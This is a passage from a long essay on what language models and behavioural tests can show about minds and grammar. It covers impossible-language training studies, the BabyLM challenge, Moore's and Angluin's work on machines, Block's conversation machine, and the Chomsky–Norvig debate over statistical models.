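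They measured learning by perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Models trained on the possible languages reached lower perplexities in fewer training steps. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models that had learned ordinary agreement separated the two better than models that had to count words.

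If "equal facility" means that every language is equally easy for a network, this result refutes the claim. Critics replied that the comparison was unfair. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* points out that the hardest language was the random shuffle, which has no word order to learn, and argues that the other difficult ones are just more complex than English. Tim Hunter separately objected in 2025 that the original study never compares impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. Its marker comes either straight after the verb or four words later, and a learner could state both rules by counting words.

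Later studies extended the test to other languages and larger models. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained GPT-2 on several natural languages and on impossible variants of each. Each language was about as easy or hard to learn as its own variants, and in some comparisons the network learned the impossible variant faster. The results did not separate the natural languages from the impossible ones, as they should have if the network had anything like a human sense of which languages are possible. Learning ordinary English more easily than one kind of scrambled English is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise human languages in general.

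*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. The table gives the increase in perplexity for each altered language compared with its unaltered counterpart. A negative figure means the altered language was easier to predict.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
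|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full reversal | +1.1% | −0.5% | – |
| Partial reversal | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Even and odd words separated | +30.3% | +15.0% | +10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |

For most alterations, the gap is much smaller in the larger models. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which a systematic rearrangement preserves. Only the random shuffle destroys meaning, because if the words of "The earth revolves around the sun" can come in any order, a reader can't tell which body revolves around the other.

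A more mundane explanation is that the larger models had already been trained on vast amounts of ordinary text before the researchers trained them further on the altered languages, whereas the GPT-2 models in the 2024 study started untrained. A model already trained on English only has to learn the alteration. People who know English can also learn to read it backwards, but that doesn't show that a child could acquire backwards English as a first language. Size alone also had less effect than the table suggests. Among the Qwen models, the gap for the fixed shuffle was 21.8 per cent at half a billion parameters and 22.5 per cent at 7 billion, and it fell only in the largest model. The gap for the random shuffle grew with size, from 33.6 to 39.3 per cent.

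In Jia and colleagues' table, reversed English is barely harder than ordinary English, even for GPT-2. But *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2 reached a final loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. The loss was 1.63 on a variant with a negation rule based on odd and even numbers. There was only one training run for each language, so chance may have contributed, and the two studies may have prepared the text differently. It is also debatable how impossible reversed English is, because reversal keeps the words of every phrase together and puts verbs after their objects, as Japanese does.

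Random and heavily scrambled text is reliably harder for networks to learn, so the experiments do not support the claim that networks learn everything equally well. But the networks' difficulties do not match the boundary between languages people can and cannot learn. They seem to depend mostly on how far an alteration breaks up nearby words that help to predict each other. This inductive bias happens to favour human languages over some of the alternatives, but it does not explain why people reject the rest.

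### Training on as much text as a child hears

Piantadosi's critics can reply that language models learn from far more text than children do. Developers trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears by adolescence. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes this advantage. Entrants train a model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, and the organisers test what it has learned. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39 per cent of the challenge's original collection of training text was of the kind a child might plausibly encounter, and much of the rest came from good-quality sources such as Wikipedia.

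One of the tests measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability in pairs such as "The rats that saw the lamp are hungry" and "The rats that saw the lamp is hungry". GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, was right in about 81 per cent of pairs after training on the smaller collection and 86 per cent after training on the larger one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. So a network can learn a good deal of English grammar from an amount of text that a person could encounter, although it still gets wrong many pairs that most adults would find easy.

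The challenge has since grown beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the fourth round, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) also appeared that year. Testing other languages is useful because a method that works for English may depend on features of English, such as its fairly fixed word order.

Training a model on as many words as a child hears does not make the training childlike. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds no agreement on what a realistic collection of text would contain, and it objects that the training methods oversimplify how children learn. A toddler hears speech in a room with people and objects and wants things from them, while a BabyLM model is trained on text, often the same text many times. The review also questions whether the tests measure knowledge of syntax, since a model may sometimes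 choose the right sentence because of which words tend to occur together.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that what a model learns from so little text depends heavily on its inductive bias, including its architecture, its random starting weights and the way the training program adjusts them. Unless researchers have independent reasons to think that children share this bias, a good score is weak evidence about children. Much therefore depends on what the learner brings to the task. The disagreement is about whether it brings rules of grammar or something more general.

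### What a trained model is evidence for

The dispute over language models mixes up three claims: that some learner can acquire grammar from text, that children acquire it the same way, and that the trained model is a theory of grammar. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Current language models have, by any ordinary standard, learned most of English grammar from text, and the BabyLM results suggest that enormous quantities of text are not essential. Mathematical work on idealised learners had already shown that a learner that looks for the simplest description of what it hears does not need a built-in grammar. Anyone who still holds that text contains too little information has to say which part of grammar the networks fail to learn. Black-box training has therefore settled much of a fifty-year argument about what a general learner can get from strings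 of words.

It does not follow that children learn this way. Steven Pinker's *Formal models of language learning* (1979) sets six conditions for a theory of how children learn language, only one of which is that it can learn the language at all. The theory must also work with the speech children hear, pass through the same stages they do, and use abilities they have at that age. Pinker found that no theory of his time met all six. Language models do well on the condition that older theories had the most trouble meeting, but researchers have far less evidence on the others. Children also make characteristic mistakes on the way to adult grammar, such as "goed" for "went", and a model's final score doesn't show whether it made them too.

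Opinions are further apart on whether a trained model is a theory of grammar. *Large language models are not about natural language* argues that models which simulate impossible languages as well as possible ones are "uninformative" about the cognitive structures that children use. This goes beyond the evidence, since the experiments found differences for many of the altered languages. A weaker version of the criticism is still serious. A theory of human grammar should explain why certain rules never occur, and a model that learns many of those rules without much difficulty doesn't explain their absence.

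Another objection, made by Csaba Veres in 2022, is that language models are better described as "corpus models", because they model only the text they were trained on. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that this confuses the training task with its result. A compressed photograph is meant to reproduce one picture as closely as possible, whereas developers want a language model to predict sentences that were not in its training text. To do this well, the model has to learn regularities of the language. The reply seems right, but it shows only that the model has captured these regularities, not that anyone can extract them from it.

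Futrell and Mahowald take a position between Piantadosi and his critics. In a 2025 article, they argued that language models can serve as model systems, much as fruit flies do for geneticists, and as demonstrations that gradual learning from use can produce grammar, but that they do not replace linguistic theory. In their reply to the article's 25 commentators, they also reject what they call the "As Good As it Gets Assumption", that research on language models will never contribute more than it does in 2026. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly recommends using models with plausible training to test linguistic hypotheses.

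In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Mahowald used language models to study how people might learn a rare English construction, found in phrases like "a beautiful five days", that puts a singular "a" before a plural noun. They removed every example from a collection of text about as large as what a child encounters, and trained new models on the rest. The models still rated the construction as more likely than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further experiments suggested that they had generalised from more common phrases like "a few days". Nobody could run this experiment on a child, because it requires controlling every sentence the learner encounters. The hypothesis that speakers can extend a common pattern to a rare one came from the two linguists, who had to formulate it before they could train a network to test it.

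## What behaviour can reveal about the inside of a system

The critics' fourth premise is that a practice without a theory of internal structure yields little insight into intelligence. This seems plausible partly because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Someone who studies a rat from outside the chamber, or a language model through its replies, might never find out how it works. For simple machines, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much an observer can learn from behaviour alone.

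### Two food dispensers

Suppose an experimenter wants a dispenser to deliver a pellet on every second press of a lever. Dispenser A does this with two internal states. Dispenser B uses four, counting presses from 0 to 3 and then starting again. The state doesn't change between presses. The table shows what a press does in each state.

| Dispenser | State before the press | Pellet? | State after the press |
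|---|---|---|---|
| A | Even | No | Odd |
| A | Odd | Yes | Even |
| B | 0 | No | 1 |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| B | 2 | No | 3 |
| B | 3 | Yes | 0 |

A starts in "even" and B starts in 0. A is in "even" whenever B is in 0 or 2, and in "odd" whenever B is in 1 or 3, because every press preserves this match. The dispensers therefore always deliver pellets on the same presses, which makes them behaviourally equivalent.

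But B's internal state shows whether the number of pellets so far is odd or even, and nothing inside A does. An engineer could find this difference by opening the casings, but no pattern of presses would reveal it.

### Moore's experiments on machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", which asks what an experimenter can learn about a machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs. ("Gedanken-experiment" is the physicists' term for a thought experiment.)

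He showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. For example, a third dispenser might behave like A for a thousand presses and then jam, which a test of 900 presses would miss. Similarly, infinitely many formal languages fit any finite set of test results, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw.

An experiment can also destroy the information it was supposed to collect. Suppose a device has a red and a blue button. In state 1 only the red button rings a bell, in state 2 only the blue one does, and in state 3 neither does. Any press puts the device in state 3. An experimenter who presses red and hears nothing knows that the device was in state 2 or 3, but can no longer find out which. With two identical copies of the device, the experimenter could press red on one and blue on the other to identify the original state.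 This kind of test is possible with a trained network, which engineers can copy exactly, but not with a rat.

Moore's other results are more encouraging. Every machine has a smallest equivalent machine, which is unique apart from the names of its states. To construct it, we treat two histories as the same state if the same further inputs would always produce the same outputs. For the dispensers, two presses are equivalent to none, so only two states remain. These are the states of A, and B splits each of them in two. Any machine that behaves like A must make at least the distinctions that A makes. Chomsky's argument about mirror-image strings, from the same year, depends on similar reasoning.

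An experimenter who knows an upper limit on the number of states can also finish testing in a finite time. If two machines with known starting states have at most n states each and behave differently at all, they do so on some sequence of no more than 2n − 1 inputs. Testing can still take far too long. With two possible inputs and a limit of twenty states, there are 2³⁹ sequences of the maximum length, or about 550 billion.

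Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, found a much faster method. According to *DFA learning*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, her algorithm can either query a teacher for the target's response to a particular input sequence or propose a complete machine. If the proposed machine is wrong, the teacher gives a sequence on which it fails.

Suppose the target is a dispenser that releases food on every third press. The learner finds that neither the first nor the second press brings food, so having pressed once looks the same as not having pressed at all, and it proposes a one-state machine that never releases food. The teacher replies that three presses bring food. The learner now also tests two further presses from each history, and finds that they bring food after one press but not from the start. It therefore separates those histories and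 soon reaches the correct three-state machine.

The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the teacher's counterexamples, and both kinds of question matter for keeping it that low. The learner could find the machine by proposals alone given unlimited time, but *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports that it could not do so in polynomial time.

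The guarantee holds only if the target is finite and a teacher can recognise a correct proposal. Angluin's learner must also restart the machine before each test, although later algorithms don't need to. Nobody can play the teacher for a rat or a language model. Random tests can replace the teacher, but then the experimenter learns only that the proposal is right for most inputs of the kind tested. Even under ideal conditions, the method would recover A when the casing contains B.

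The smallest machine also does not specify how a system gets from one state to the next. A dispenser could store "odd" in a relay, a cog or a pattern of activity across many artificial neurons. In Marr's terms, such experiments can determine what a system computes and how much it must keep track of, but not its procedure or its hardware.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists who had rejected behaviourism ran into a similar limit in the 1970s, when they disagreed about the format of mental images. Some thought a person who imagines the letter R uses something like a picture, with points laid out in space. Others thought the mind stores an abstract description composed of propositions, such as "a curve joins an upright line at the top".

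Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data cannot settle which format mental images take. A format predicts nothing until someone specifies the processes that operate on it, so experiments always test the two together. A theory with the wrong format can therefore still fit the data if its processes are changed to compensate.

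He divided the processes into encoding (E), which turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, transformation (T), which turns one representation into another, and decoding (D), which produces a response. Let f be a rule that translates each picture into a description without losing any of the distinctions between pictures, and let f⁻¹ translate back. Then a description theory with the following processes mimics the picture theory:

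- E\*(S) = f(E(S))
- T\*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))
- D\*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J))

Here J is any description. Where the picture theory goes from picture I to picture T(I), the description theory goes from f(I) to f(T(I)), because f⁻¹ cancels f. Any response D\* produces is the same as the picture theory's. The two theories match at every step, so they also predict the same response times if each step takes equally long in both.

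Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. People take longer when the letter is further from upright, which suggests that they rotate a picture in their heads. In the picture model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns it upright in small steps, and compares it with a stored grid. In Anderson's alternative, the mind holds a list of strokes, lengths and angles, including a number for the direction of the letter's axis, and changes that number in small steps. If each 10-degree step takes 20 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes 120 milliseconds in both models.

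Anderson argued that assuming the second model changes a number slowly is no more arbitrary than assuming a picture rotates slowly. The slow change might seem artificial because the model could change the number at once.

### Response times, simplicity and the brain

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusion. Among other fallacies, he alleged that Anderson assumed an invertible function connecting the states of rival theories. The objection is serious because the proof depends on this function, the rule f. If a description leaves out details that a picture contains, no rule can recover the picture from the description, and an experiment on those details might separate the theories. But Anderson had stated the condition openly, and he believed that any picture could be described completely enough. The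 disagreement is therefore about whether psychologists' actual theories meet the condition.

Response times are more useful than the theorem suggests, provided that researchers accept some limits on what a mind can do. A child who adds by counting on in ones needs fifteen steps to add 27 and 15, but only five to add 27 and 5. A child who adds in columns should take about the same time over both. But that child could match the counter's times by deliberately pausing, and researchers can rule this out only by assuming that nobody pauses for no reason. The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn considered such comparisons the main evidence for choosing between computational theories. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that they can help researchers choose only if the supposed steps can be linked to brain states.

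Anderson also discussed efficiency. Cooper and Peter Podgorny had found that people recognise polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6, whereas matching verbal material seems to take longer when it is more complex. A theory with a single format could reproduce this pattern by assuming that the mind does not use its fast matching process for words, an assumption Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". But he doubted the polygon result, because the incorrect alternatives for the complex polygons had more points out of place, so people could spot them while remembering less of the shape.

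His own criteria of simplicity and efficiency also conflicted. A single format would be simpler, since one set of laws would cover both words and pictures. Three formats would be more efficient, by analogy with a programming language that has lists for symbols, arrays for spatial data and strings for text. He concluded that such considerations might show how many formats there are, but probably not what they are like.

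He made an exception for decisive physiological evidence, which he thought unlikely. Researchers have looked for it since. In *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) argued that people can use depictive representations as well as propositions, and declared the debate over. In *Mental Imagery*, Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015) reported that seen and imagined pictures share low-level features in the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field.

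*Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* (2024) describes the role of the early visual cortex in imagery as still intensely disputed after more than three decades of brain imaging. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) reports no significant activity there during imagery, but states that this does not prove the region was uninvolved.

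Varun Wadia and colleagues published more direct evidence in April 2026. They recorded from single neurons further along the visual pathway in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Their preprint, *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, reports that about 80 per cent of the neurons that responded to pictures used a code in which each neuron signals an object's position along some dimension. Nearly half of the same neurons became active again when the patients imagined the objects. The Simons Foundation's *seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) reports that the researchers could use the code to guess what a patient was imagining, and that their guesses were either right or close, such as a pot instead of a teacup.

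This is strong evidence that seeing and imagining share a code, and Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) agree in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*. But both sides of the 1978 debate already accepted that imagery and perception use the same representation. They disagreed about its format, and a neuron that signals a position along one dimension looks like neither a dot in a picture nor a clause in a description. Brain recordings may show that neither format was quite right, which response times could hardly have done.

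### Block's conversation machine

Anderson's rival theories each attribute fairly elaborate processing to the mind, but in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does almost none. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because a judge may be gullible or prejudiced, Block first replaces the test with a better behaviourist definition, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

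His machine stores every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds one that begins with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence, and so on. The argument runs as follows:

1. On the behaviourist definition, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks is intelligent.
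2. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so a large enough team could in principle list all the sensible ones.
3. A machine that searches this list has the capacity to respond sensibly.
4. The machine is not intelligent.

So the behaviourist definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Block excludes only certain kinds of process, such as looking up a stored reply. He would call Martians intelligent if they acted like people but thought in a different way.

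Block's argument depends mainly on the claim that the machine lacks intelligence. He supports it with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but the grandmasters came up with all the moves. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that same conversation. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, not its inner process. Defending this objection requires finding something wrong with the behaviour, which is difficult because Block stipulates that every reply is as good as a person's.

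A behaviourist can also object that the machine stops after an hour, while a person could continue. Block replies that people eventually stop too, because they die. The behaviourist could say that people would continue if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, but that reply separates memory and motivation from the mechanism that produces language, so it is already a theory about what is inside a person.

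The machine's size is the most obvious difficulty. Block cites George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If a conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block suggests storing a tree with only one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's fifty remarks multiply the possibilities. This still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

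Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This is a good answer to a philosopher who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, but it is much less helpful for working out what is inside a real system. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, so it cannot store a separate reply for each of 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. If such a system responds sensibly to remarks that nobody prepared it for, it must build its replies from parts that it uses in many different conversations.

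Newell and Simon suggested a definition along these lines when they wrote that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that anyone who adds this condition to the behaviourist definition has conceded his point, because the condition concerns the process. He also doubts that the condition is correct, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful. Both replies seem right. But an observer can often measure a system's size without any theory of how it works, and size and behaviour together rule out Block's machine.

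This is close to Moore's result about machines with a known limit on their number of states. Block's machine is an extreme version of dispenser B. It has a separate state for every history, even when two histories require the same replies from then on.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Skinner would have liked much of this argument. But in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world, however it was built or trained.

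The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can fully observe its current state, and that every state can be reached from every other. Taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and it always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Its success rate must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0 is optimal.

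Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate every P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer offers the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose that pressing a lever brings food with a probability of 0.7, and the agent can choose between two goals, getting food at most r times in ten presses or getting it more than r times. Its actions show which goal it is pursuing. When r is 6, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance of success. When r is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62 per cent chance. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability of food is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70.

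The table gives the maximum error for an event with a probability of 0.5.

| Sub-goals in sequence (n) | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | At least half as successful (δ = 0.5) | At least a tenth as successful (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An agent that can pursue long enough goals must therefore carry accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.01, a perfect agent with n = 51 could be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself.

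Richens and colleagues also prove that no such result holds for agents that pursue only immediate results. An agent that always presses the better of two levers needs to know which is better, but its choices don't reveal whether the levers produce a reward 70 and 60 per cent of the time or 20 and 10. Many Skinner box experiments are close to this case. Tolman, by contrast, learned something about his rats' knowledge by changing what they had reason to seek or avoid.

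Real agents will rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the error bound guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny compared with a city or a conversation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything, and shows that goals made of only two different sub-goals are enough.

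### Why the three results are compatible

Moore showed that some internal states can't be determined from behaviour, and Block described a machine that converses sensibly with hardly any processing. A theorem that every capable agent has a world model might seem to contradict both.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't contradict Moore, because their method uses only the agent's choices. Two agents that behave identically therefore yield the same model, however different they are inside. The model describes the environment, and the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent stores it as a map, a list of probabilities or a tangle of weights.

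The theorem is also compatible with Block's argument. A lookup table that lists a good action for every history and every goal would satisfy the assumptions, so an observer could extract accurate probabilities from it even though it only returns stored entries. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. To count as an internal representation like Tolman's cognitive map, the model would have to help produce the behaviour. The theorem does not show that it does, and so establishes less than the paper's title suggests. To show this, researchers have to look inside the agent, or at least know its size.

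### What follows for the fourth premise

Behaviour can reveal only what all systems that behave the same way have in common. It can show which histories a system must distinguish and, if the system reaches enough different goals, what information about its surroundings it must carry. It does not show whether the system has redundant states, how it encodes the information or what steps it takes to use it. To narrow these down, an observer needs further facts, such as how much the system can store, how fast its parts work or what its neurons are doing.

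The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can learn about a mind without first having a theory of its internal structure. Chomsky himself ruled out a whole class of mechanisms for English by considering only which sentences speakers accept. The premise is much more plausible if it concerns the procedure in Marr's sense, because correct sums alone don't reveal whether a network carries tens.

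Behaviour can determine some of a system's internal structure, but only through well-chosen tests, which training a network does not supply. Angluin's learner chooses its own queries, and Richens and colleagues choose goals for which the agent's actions reveal its predictions. A low error on the training task shows that a network does well on inputs like those it was trained on. It may still fail on a related task, as researchers found when they trained a network to predict planetary orbits and then tested it on the forces between the bodies.

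## Accurate prediction and scientific explanation

A network that predicts where planets will go, but not the forces that move them, is open to a criticism Chomsky made in 2011. At the MIT symposium, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him whether AI and cognitive science were moving towards learning statistical patterns from enormous amounts of experience. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky replied that some researchers now counted approximating "unanalyzed data" as a success, and that he knew of no precedent for this in the history of science.

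The comparison with behaviourism comes from Katz, who interviewed Chomsky the following year. Chomsky didn't use the word "behaviourism" in his answer to Pinker or in the interview, though he found it plausible that associationism had led neuroscientists to look for the wrong things in the brain. The comparison is still fair in one respect, because Watson wanted psychology to predict responses, and a computer with enough recordings of a person might do that very well without anyone understanding the person.

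### Replacing the physics department

Chomsky asked Katz to imagine someone who wants to abolish the physics department and do physics the "right" way, by feeding endless videotapes of the view from a window into the biggest and fastest computer and letting it work out statistically what will happen next. Chomsky thought the computer would predict the scene much better than physicists could. A physicist who knows the laws of motion can't predict where a particular leaf will land, because that depends on every gust of wind. But the computer's owners would not learn from its forecasts why leaves fall, or that a leaf and a stone would fall side by side in a vacuum.

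If so, better prediction does not guarantee better understanding. Chomsky applied this to language. He said that with more text and better statistics, a program can approximate the archives of the Wall Street Journal more closely without its makers learning anything about the language.

For Chomsky, understanding starts with a puzzle about a simple case. In the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", "instinctively" goes with "swim", although "fly" is closer and makes more sense. Finding the nearest verb would be easier to compute, but speakers rely on the structure of the sentence instead. Chomsky asked why, and answered that word order may play no part in the system that builds sentences. A program could learn to interpret such sentences correctly without anyone asking why speakers interpret them that way.

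He also thought that data alone would not tell a scientist what to measure. Around 1640, an experimenter planted a willow branch in earth he had dried and weighed, and gave it only water. The tree grew but the earth weighed the same, so the experimenter concluded that water had turned into wood. His weighing was careful, but nobody yet knew that plants also take in something from the air, and more measurements of the same kind would not have revealed it.

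Chomsky approved of some uses of statistics. In 1955 he had suggested that listeners could find the boundaries between words by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. After "pi", for example, "geon" is fairly likely, but almost anything can follow "pigeon". Charles Yang later showed that in English this method finds syllables instead of words. It works much better with the added constraint that each word has one main stress. Chomsky accepted this as a success because it combined statistics with a known property of language.

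In Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, the linguist Mark Liberman, a former student of Chomsky's, separated two of Chomsky's arguments. The first was that the goal of science is explanation, and the second was that contrived experiments are preferable to observations of things in their natural state. Liberman largely accepted the first but thought the second misrepresented Chomsky's own example, the study of bee communication. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for this work, began it because a distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory tests that bees were colour-blind, which seemed absurd to anyone who had watched them among flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how a single bee spent each day of its 25-day life. In 2005 researchers were still gluing radar transponders to bees, and had tracked only 17. Liberman suspected that they would have welcomed tracks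 of thousands or millions.

The thought experiment also leaves open what would be inside the computer. It might have come to use something like the laws of motion, because they help with prediction, even if its owners understood nothing. In that case the physicists could study the computer.

### Norvig's reply

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, answered Chomsky's panel remarks in his 2011 essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He attributed five claims to Chomsky and replied to each.

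Norvig answered the claim that engineering success is irrelevant to science by arguing that success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right. He had spent 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities, and he saw nobody switch the other way. He also estimated that ideas descended from Claude Shannon, who modelled text statistically in the 1940s, earn several trillion dollars a year, while those descended from Chomsky earn well under a billion. This mostly supports the claim that the methods are useful, which Chomsky had already granted. Popularity is also ambiguous evidence. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) argues that the present crisis in Chomsky's school reflects its limited social ambitions and has little to do with rigour.

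Chomsky compared the accurate description of linguistic facts to collecting butterflies. Norvig replied that science needs both facts and theories, and that gathering facts has usually been most of the work. He reviewed then-current issues of the journals Science and Cell and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged every item to be more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight. He admitted that he might be biased and that every item also contained some theory. An article that measures the efficiency of a new light-emitting material relies on someone else's theory of electrons, so the survey is weak evidence that description can do without explanation.

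The third claim was that statistical models are incomprehensible. Norvig agreed that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them, but said that researchers can learn from where a model succeeds and fails. On a smaller scale, counting can correct a theory such as the spelling rule "i before e except after c". In a trillion words of English text, about 177 of every 10,000 words contain "ie" and 46 contain "ei", so "i before e" alone is right 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after c" lowers this to 75 per cent, because words such as "science" and "ancient" make "cie" nearly three times as common as "cei". Norvig conceded that a bigger table of letter sequences would produce more accurate spelling without giving concise insight into how spelling works. Such insight would require a model that represents sounds, syllables and the languages that words come from.

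Chomsky also held that the models work in the wrong way, since people don't choose their next word by looking it up in a table of probabilities. Norvig accepted this criticism of simple word chains but not of probabilistic models in general. A listener who hears a noisy signal has to work out what the speaker most likely meant, which is a question about probability. Chomsky had also observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order were both new to English speakers, but only the first was grammatical. A statistical model by Fernando Pereira made the first about 200,000 times more probable than the second. Norvig trained a cruder model on books published before 1955, so that the training data could not include Chomsky's example, and it still made the first about 10,000 times more probable.

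The last claim was that mathematicians had proved language unlearnable from examples, so most of it must be innate. In 1967 E. M. Gold showed that for some broad classes of grammar, no learner who hears only correct sentences can be certain of finding exactly the right one. A learner who guesses too permissive a grammar never hears a sentence that contradicts it. Two years later J. J. Horning showed that a learner can identify a probabilistic grammar to within any small margin of error. Such a learner can infer that a kind of sentence is probably not allowed if it should be common but never turns up. Norvig agreed that people have some innate ability to learn language, but thought nobody knew whether it was specific to language.

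Two of Norvig's examples bring out the disagreement better than these replies do. He called Newton's law of gravity a trained model, since physicists estimate its constant G from noisy measurements:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. Norvig thought that Chomsky objected only to models with enormous numbers of parameters, not to models like this one. But the measurements fix only one number in this formula, and Newton had to supply the rest, whereas the data determine almost everything in a neural network.

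The other example concerns the US Supreme Court, whose justices each shake hands with all the others when they meet. With n justices there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table that lists the totals for zero to nine justices gives the same answers, including 36 for nine. Norvig considered the formula and the table the same theory, because they agree in every case. He added that the formula is more useful if Congress enlarges the court to ten justices, since it gives 45 and the table has no entry for ten. Chomsky could take that as a concession, because the ability to deal with a new case is a large part of what people mean by understanding.

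### Two cultures of modelling

Norvig thought the most relevant contribution to the debate was *Statistical Modeling*, by the statistician Breiman (2001). Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into results. Someone who analyses the results may want to predict future ones or learn how the box works, and Breiman described two cultures that pursue these goals differently.

Breiman assigned 98 per cent of statisticians to the data-modelling culture, in which researchers assume that the box contains a fairly simple mechanism and use the data to estimate its parameters. He described a study of whether a university paid women less than men. The researchers assumed that salary was a weighted sum of the person's sex and 25 measures of academic performance, found that the weight for sex was statistically significant, and took this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected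 that such conclusions are about the model, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly.

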